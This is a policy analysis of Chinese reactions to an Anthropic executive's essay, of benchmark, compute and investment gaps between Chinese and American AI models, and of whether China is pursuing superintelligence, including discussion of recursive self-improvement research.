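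The essay only partly supports the Global Times reading, though. The slowdown Amodei proposed would apply to American companies, including Anthropic, and his case for it rests mostly on dangers such as people losing control of AI systems or terrorists using them to make weapons. An executive who wanted only to hold China back could have asked for chip controls and left out the slowdown proposal, which angered President Trump. The editorial's claim that Amodei wanted to shut China out of global governance also fits badly with his statement that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Amodei seems to have wanted both a safer pace and a bigger American lead. The Chinese critics were right about the lead, but the essay does not support their view that safety was a pretext.

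### A DeepSeek engineer's post

Some of the strongest criticism came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 13 September he published a personal post on the messaging service WeChat about living alongside AI that outperforms people. Zhang (2026) translates long passages from it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips carry out a model's calculations efficiently. He expected that AI would match his work within six months to a year, and that he would have to earn his living as a "mecha pilot" directing AI agents.

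Liu said he carried on because slacking off, or even sabotaging a training run, would not save his career. Other companies' models would improve anyway and end it, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American developers make a similar argument about China. But Liu was talking about other companies in general, and would presumably have felt the same pressure if all of them had been Chinese.

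Liu distrusted Anthropic because he feared a monopoly. He thought AI could lead either to a communist society, with much higher living standards for everyone, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and ordinary people have only weak AI. He believed the best AI should be "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way", and did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to do that. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu said his fear of monopoly was also why he had chosen DeepSeek, which publishes its models.

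Zhang calls the comparison with Hitler abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system. Amodei worries about an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, much as Liu worries about an American company having it, and neither trusts the other side to share it.

The post got more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news article *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026). Liu then wrote that the views were his own and that complaining about Anthropic had not been the point. By 18 September, when Zhang's article appeared, DeepSeek had neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. It would be a mistake to take the post for company policy.

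### Admiration for American tools

Anthropic, the company that Liu attacked, blocks users in China, but startups, researchers and enthusiasts there have found increasingly elaborate ways around the block, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Many of them consider Claude the most capable AI assistant in the world. When Anthropic cut off any business under Chinese ownership, wherever it was registered, *When Claude Leaves China*, an article in the developers' newsletter DataFunTalk, praised Claude for following complicated instructions without losing track, then discussed possible Chinese replacements.

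Alibaba's dispute with Anthropic also shows how far the tools had spread. After the accusation in June, Alibaba classed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as high-risk software and told all its staff to uninstall it, which suggests that some of them had been using it.

Chinese developers can easily both admire and resent American AI, since those who depend on Claude have more to lose from a ban than those who never liked it. Chinese commentators cite Anthropic's restrictions as a reason to use open models, which no foreign company can switch off. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes a column on the Chinese news site Guancha that makes a related argument about privacy. Anthropic had said it could trace some queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories, and the columnist called this the best possible advertisement for open-source AI.

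Respect for American AI can include fear of it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private worry in China about a powerful closed model that China could not get. Chinese companies may also be counting on American safety work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from what American laboratories learn about security and keeping AI under control. They would benefit only if the American laboratories succeed and share their methods.

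### What Chinese scholars think of American policy

Chinese specialists on the United States can be more precise than the newspapers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai gave a long interview to Guancha in August 2026, a month before Amodei's essay, which is available in English as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai divides American policy into three stages:

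- In his first term, Trump restricted particular companies, such as Huawei, and particular deals.
- Biden restricted the means of building advanced AI in general, including chips, chipmaking equipment and software. The administration called this a "small yard, high fence", but Cai says the yard kept growing.
- In his second term, Trump has also tried to get the rest of the world to run on American AI.

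According to Cai, all three administrations saw China as America's most important competitor in AI. Cai finds the same consensus in both parties and throughout the industry, where people agree that America should compete but disagree about how to do it and how much to sacrifice for it.

Yet Cai sees no single American position. Cai says the Defense Department worries about worst cases, the Commerce Department about American companies losing markets, and the State Department about whether allies will follow. Cai also notes that Nvidia and Anthropic disagree over chip sales, and attributes Anthropic's stance partly to a belief that America's strategic advantage should come before short-term revenue. Xiao Qian, writing in the Global Times, was less generous and treated the restrictions Amodei wanted as a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position.

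Cai thinks American pressure could make Chinese AI stronger, as many people in both countries say it will, but only after higher costs and a long effort. It might instead leave China further behind if companies respond with duplicate projects and poor substitutes. Cai also wants limited cooperation, above all to ensure that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Other scholars at Fudan had already taken an Anthropic proposal for a pause seriously enough to study it. An analysis from the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, explained that under the proposal, leading laboratories would jointly slow or stop training their most advanced models to gain time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

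### What the public thinks

Online comments give some idea of how people outside government reacted, but they are a poor guide to opinion in the country as a whole. Zhang read the comments under Liu's post, along with responses to it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social network Xiaohongshu, and found them overwhelmingly supportive. Some people praised DeepSeek for wanting to include everyone. Others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or said Amodei's warnings were tired alarmism.

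The people who comment on a DeepSeek engineer's post mostly belong to China's technology community and probably have strong feelings about the company. Censorship also makes their comments harder to interpret. In the post, Liu broke off a remark about communism because he worried that it would not get past the censors. If a popular author is that cautious, commenters may be too, and readers cannot tell which comments are missing.

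A survey with a proper sample would solve the first problem but only part of the second. Foreign organisations need official approval to run surveys in China, which limits the questions they can ask. People who suspect that officials might see their answers also have a reason to give safe ones, especially about the United States or their own government's policies. Questions about using AI at work are less sensitive, but a person can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still distrust the American companies that make it. High enthusiasm in a poll would therefore be weak evidence of Chinese views of America.

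### Where Chinese beliefs about America look mistaken

The clearest mistake is to treat the American government and its AI companies as one actor. Some American executives wanted to slow AI development, while officials such as House Speaker Mike Johnson refused any moratorium. Experts in Qi's Global Times article of 16 September said these positions only appeared to conflict, because both sides wanted to contain China.

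Both sides did want to stay ahead of China, as Cai also observes, but that doesn't mean they shared a plan. Trump blamed the calls to slow down on "very negative forces". In March 2026 Anthropic had sued the Defense Department, which had moved to blacklist the company after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* notes that Chinese commentators discussed the quarrel at length. The Chinese technology site 36Kr even argued that Anthropic was using the threat from China to win its contract dispute with the Pentagon, a theory that makes sense only if the company and the government were on different sides.

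Robert Jervis argued that people commonly see a rival state's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is, partly because they can't see the internal arguments that produced it. Americans make the same mistake about China when they take a Global Times editorial for a government decision.

Another mistake is to assume that American fears about AI are insincere. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, Zhang met a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Zhang told him that Amodei supports export controls because he prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and expects AI to bring enormous power. The man could hardly believe that this was the whole explanation. Zhang argues that analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls carefully but miss the "wholehearted convictions and internecine conflicts" behind American policy. One conversation can't establish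 how Chinese analysts think, but the Global Times articles fit Zhang's description. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is part of the evidence that the fears are sincere. It frightened many Americans that month, but Zhang writes that people in China regarded it sceptically.

American policy has made both mistaken views easier to believe. Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the security agencies made the same accusation months later. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei asked for, but the Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centres matched one of the chip measures in the essay. The department may have had its own reasons, but an official in Beijing would have seen the American government reject what the essay proposed on safety and act on part of what it proposed on China.

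## How far behind the United States is Chinese AI?

By most outside estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 matched the best American models from three to eight months earlier. China was much further behind in computing power and private investment, but its open-weight models were the world's most downloaded. People can therefore cite real figures to argue either that China has caught up or that America is far ahead.

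### Differences in score

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare two models' scores on the same tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points by early December. American companies had released more models in the meantime, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a launch-day ranking goes out of date quickly.

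Some publications express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record. That can't be right if both figures use the same scale, because the March gap was smaller.

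Stanford's figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so a percentage lead means very little. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7% ahead of one rated 1,460, and under the rating formula, voters should prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing anyone's vote.

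### Months behind

Another method is to take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that reached it, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over several years. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

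Kimi's lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared, so a lag measured at launch is the shortest. In July, analysts thought the earlier Kimi K3 could cut the gap to "weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), but Raschka counted a lag of 95 days at K3's release.

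Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI later found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. A Mozilla report also found a four-month gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Both four-month figures are for open-weight models, so they leave out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

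The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has found longer gaps. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own tests implied about two months. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released the previous December.

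Estimates for hacking ability are similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap was still several months, though open-weight models had become much better at hacking.

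A gap measured in months is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving. If models improve faster, a three-month lag means a bigger difference in ability than it used to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began adding step-by-step reasoning to their models.

### One pair of models, two impressions

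CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
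| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference there is about one problem. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models get almost every problem right and a better model couldn't score much higher. PortBench is far from saturated, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on its questions.

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

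This formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 99.8%, a difference that a short test would barely detect. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would think the two models were equally capable. Across the full set of tests, DeepSeek's model was closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

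GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. It scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OTIS-AIME but got only 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus.

### Tuning, distillation and unreleased models

Developers can train for well-known public tests, deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Training for the public tests would explain the difference, but the private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker.

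Developers also choose which results to publish. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Kimi K3 also tied Sol in Arena's text ranking (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

But a week later, hacking tests showed K3 well behind the top American models. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

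CAISI has a stake in the answer too. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench. But CAISI committed to its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's scores by 5–10%.

Distillation can make the measured gap smaller than the gap between what each country's developers could do alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate homegrown abilities from those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If American companies slowed down, a Chinese company that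 relied heavily on distillation would have fewer new abilities to copy, so a three-month lag doesn't mean that China would draw level after a three-month American pause.

Washington and American companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in November. In the newsletter *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, technology commentator Parekh (2026) suggested that the American lead could grow to nine months, from three to six. No Chinese model trained entirely under the new restrictions has yet tested this forecast.

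Unreleased models probably make the true gap longer than most estimates. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Leaving out a strong model that the government has withdrawn also makes the gap look smaller, even though no Chinese model has improved. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Kimi K3 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Chinese companies may have private models too, but they have less computing power for them.

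### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

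Chips are the main constraint on Chinese AI. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's chips provide roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia's, because they are slower and Huawei makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think export controls make it unlikely to catch up. Electricity is China's advantage. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, Yew and Wen (2026) report that China's huge construction of power plants could help narrow the gap. Cheap power lets Huawei run less efficient chips but doesn't help it make more of them.

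China's 10% share probably understates what its companies can use, because it doesn't count chips they rent abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before Washington's November rule on foreign data centres. Smuggling adds an unknown amount. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

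One reason American models are only months ahead, despite an estimated advantage of about seven to one in computing power, is that it is cheaper to follow than to lead. According to Stewart, the price of a given level of AI performance falls faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A company that arrives a few months late can also use methods that others have already tested. But companies need computing power to serve customers too, so China's shortage could slow the spread of AI even if its best model stayed close to the frontier.

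### Investment

The gap in private investment is wider still. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. These figures leave out much of China's state funding, so they overstate the total investment gap.

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) puts China's planned spending at $532 billion over five years. This is the only recent figure, and it comes from a little-known site, Auton AI News. If it is right, China plans to spend an average of about $106 billion a year, about a sixth of the $650 billion that four American companies had announced for 2026.

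Chinese developers can still raise money. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that whether open models can earn enough to attract further investment is the long-term question, and that the answer depends more on economics than on technical ability. It rejects the simple story that China is sure to catch up.

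### Use

Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to a June 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may never run a model they download while another serves millions of customers from a single copy. The same article says ChatGPT remains far ahead among consumers worldwide. Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, had 155 million weekly users.

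A Huxiu article gave more weight to users' reports than to test scores. It found Chinese models close to American ones on short tasks and conversation in Chinese, but less reliable on long programming jobs, where they lost track of information or went wrong after many steps. It estimated that they would need another one to two years to catch up on complex programming, longer than any test-based estimate.

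Many customers may prefer a cheap, adequate model to the best one. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States has bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Within about a week, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's American download chart. News reports repeated that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions.

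The figure of $5.576 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with export controls, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the $294,000 that DeepSeek later said it spent on the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Comparing the figure with an American company's whole budget was therefore misleading.

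Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, companies would buy fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

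Later evidence went against the more alarmed reactions. American companies spent far more on chips, not less. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and CAISI's tests that September found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of tests in December 2024, but GPT-4o was seven months old by then. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release, so R1 was a poor basis for predicting that China would rapidly overtake the United States.

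Dismissing R1 as a trick was also a mistake. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Dividing this by the chip-hours DeepSeek reported gives about 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip. An H800 can do that, so the reported chip-hours are plausible.

DeepSeek's efficiency was also real. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month after R1, took almost 90 times as much computing power to train as R1 by Epoch's estimates, yet scored about the same on the Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, took about eight times as much as R1 and scored two points higher. The chip controls had not stopped DeepSeek from competing, and the Chinese releases of 2026 show that R1 was not a fluke.

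### Which claims the numbers support

It is fair to say that Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, since the leading Chinese one was about three months ahead of the leading American one in December 2026. Chinese models are also level or nearly level with American models in school mathematics and close in everyday conversation. But the numbers don't support a claim of parity at the frontier, because every model that led Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, and the 2026 evaluations found Chinese models well behind on difficult programming and hacking.

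Americans can reasonably claim a large lead in computing power that is likely to last several years, but they can't count on as long a lead in what models can do. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 worked out by itself how to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, and Z.ai can't take it back. For most purposes, an American official would do better to plan on a lead in capabilities of three to eight months, and allow for a longer one if the best American models are still private.

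## Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

China is probably not trying to build superintelligence first, at least as a national project. The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and no outsider has found a state programme that gathers the country's chips, money and scientists to reach superintelligence before the United States. But several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and some are working on models that help train their successors.

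Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing. His chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) rejects the story of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival could undo. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out evidence about China in a 2025 article for The Wire China. Rendall and colleagues concluded more cautiously in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

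The argument has four premises:

- The government's main AI programme aims at diffusion.
- The current five-year plan mentions AGI only briefly and cautiously.
- The state has not pooled the country's computing power.
- Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones.

If Beijing believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, it would presumably set a target, concentrate its resources and spend as much as it could. Outsiders have not seen it take these steps, which suggests that it doesn't hold this belief, but they may not see everything China is doing.

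### What the plans ask for

The AI+ Initiative, the government's main AI programme, sets targets for AI use. In guidelines of August 2025, the State Council called for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no comparable target for building the world's most capable model. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect the programme to the wish of China's leaders to move away from growth based on cheap exports, which they hope AI will help them do. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a July commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, praised the initiative's progress, giving as examples robots on production lines and robots that inspect equipment high above ground or underground.

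The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, goes a little further. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation given by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). The next sentence returns to deployment, directing officials to "promote" general-purpose and industry-specific models side by side. "Explore" is a weaker instruction than "promote", and the passage sets no date or budget for AGI. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

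Even so, the plan weakens one point made in The Wire China, that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They still have no target, but the state now officially wants people to work towards AGI.

Party writers have tended to play down grand ideas about AI. In June, the magazine Hongqi Wengao, a sister publication of Qiushi, asked three scholars to discuss the technology. One of them, Yang Jianlei, quoted the new plan and described AI as a "production tool" (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)). Yang wrote that people do not really want a second kind of mind, independent of humans, and warned that myths about AI could lead to strategic misjudgement. This language differs greatly from that of American laboratories, though a scholar's article does not bind the Chinese government.

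The plan also uses more competitive language, calling on China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of technology, a military metaphor for ground from which an army can control the land below. An American could reasonably read this as describing a race, but Chinese writers use the phrase very freely. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that every major country sees AI as a key to the commanding heights of future development. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan called on China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. The phrase is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but it fits leadership in industrial applications at least as well as leadership in superintelligence.

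### One term with two meanings

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The first two characters, *tongyong*, describe anything that works in many settings, so the term can refer to an ordinary chatbot that writes both emails and computer code, or to a machine that equals people at most intellectual work. Always translating it as "AGI" will make Chinese policy look like a race, but always using "general-purpose AI" will hide a real ambition.

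Qian thinks readers could safely choose the weaker meaning of 通用人工智能 when it appeared in Chinese policy in 2017, but not in 2026. The new plan has a separate term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, which Chinese companies already sell. If the two terms meant the same thing, the planners would be telling companies to explore a path to something they already have.

This is a good argument for reading the term as AGI, but it doesn't show what the planners think AGI is. The passage mentions the term alongside robots, AI agents and "swarm intelligence", in which many agents work together, but does not mention superintelligence.

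### A scattered supply of chips

A crash programme would probably begin with chips. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of large state investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Chinese government had instead tried to get more computing power and data to companies of every size, which spreads resources out. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai all train separate models and compete for the same customers.

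By a rough calculation, a Chinese project that controlled every AI chip in the country would have roughly as much computing power as one large American company. About 10% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, where several companies divide it. If five American companies had equal shares, each would have about 14%. The Chinese project would do worse in practice, because chips of different makes in different provinces are hard to combine into one training run, and most of them are busy serving customers. But a government that thought superintelligence was close might well accept those drawbacks.

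China could still change course. Yang lists the "new whole-nation system", the state's power to concentrate resources on important technologies, among the country's advantages in AI. Yang wants to use it to support long, risky basic research and avoid duplicate projects. The state could also use that power to race for superintelligence, so foreign analysts would be unwise to treat the present arrangement as permanent.

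### Does low spending show a lack of desire?

The premise about spending is the weakest of the four. Private investment in AI is far lower in China than in the United States, but companies that can't buy enough advanced chips have less to spend money on. Low investment could mean that Chinese companies don't want to race or that they can't.

The chip shortage explains much of what the companies do. They rent Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers find plenty of buyers, so demand clearly exceeds legal supply. Yang admits that foreigners still control China's access to high-end training chips. In an article for Brookings, Kyle Chan writes that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy have together pushed developers to compete in other ways.

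The government's own choices are more revealing. It limited imports of Nvidia's Hopper chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, which is among the best evidence that China's leaders do not expect a decisive moment soon. If they expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the winner would take everything, they would probably have bought all the chips they could get. Beijing may have feared becoming dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. That fear is sensible in a contest lasting decades, but it would matter much less in one that was about to end.

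Qian argues that the chip shortage also gives Chinese researchers an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power is not decisive. If intelligence has to come from robots learning in the physical world, for example, China's factories are an advantage and its chip shortage matters less. Qian thinks these incentives developed together with the state's interest in deployment and sincere scientific belief. If so, there may be no clear answer to whether China lacks the desire to build superintelligence or the chips to do it.

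Yang also presents the chip shortage as an advantage, writing that foreign restrictions could free China from the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, proposed judging models by "Intelligence Efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Both ideas might be less attractive if China had all the chips it wanted.

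### Companies that want AGI

At least one Chinese company, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), has had AGI as its long-term goal since it was founded, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. The company prefers a practical definition of AGI based on behaviour. Under one common version, AI counts as AGI once it matches average human performance across a wide range of abilities, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

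Other founders have been just as open about AGI. Liang Wenfeng said in 2025 that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and programming, natural language, and multimodality (handling images, sound and text together). Yan Junjie, the head of MiniMax, considers AGI inherently multimodal. In January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent spoke (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*).

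Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, said in a September 2025 speech that the eventual goal is to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. He argues that AI can't improve itself indefinitely on existing data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. As AI spreads into the physical world, he says, it can gather its own experience, build its own training systems and upgrade its own design. Wu was directly stating the ambition that worries Americans.

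Founders have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Alibaba sells cloud computing, which superintelligence would require in huge amounts. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave an interview about AGI shortly before the company went public. But sales motives don't explain everything these people say. At the January summit, Tang warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", which a salesman would have had little reason to say.

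The companies' work matters more than the terms they use for it. Many American researchers expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI, which then does better research. If that process accelerates enough, they call it an intelligence explosion. Chinese executives now discuss the idea openly. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong forum post, 2026).

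Some of the work on recursive self-improvement began without that name. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that recorded AI agents at work, used the records to train the model further, and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. By February 2026, AI was writing 80% of the new code at MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as a purely commercial business. Qian points out that neither organisation used the term. The Shanghai researchers presented their project as a contribution to the government's AI+ targets.

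American export controls have also encouraged Chinese work on using AI to speed up AI development. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built AscendGYM, a test of how well AI can write kernels (low-level chip programs) for Huawei's Ascend chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 482* that this would help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his reasoning is straightforward. If AI can make Huawei's chips run faster, Chinese companies will have more computing power for improving their AI.

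None of this proves that the companies are racing to superintelligence, because automating programmers' work saves a business money whether or not its managers have thought about an intelligence explosion. But such automation could also move a Chinese company towards superintelligence without the company announcing that goal or even adopting it. Analysts who count how often "AGI" appears in speeches and policy documents could miss such progress.

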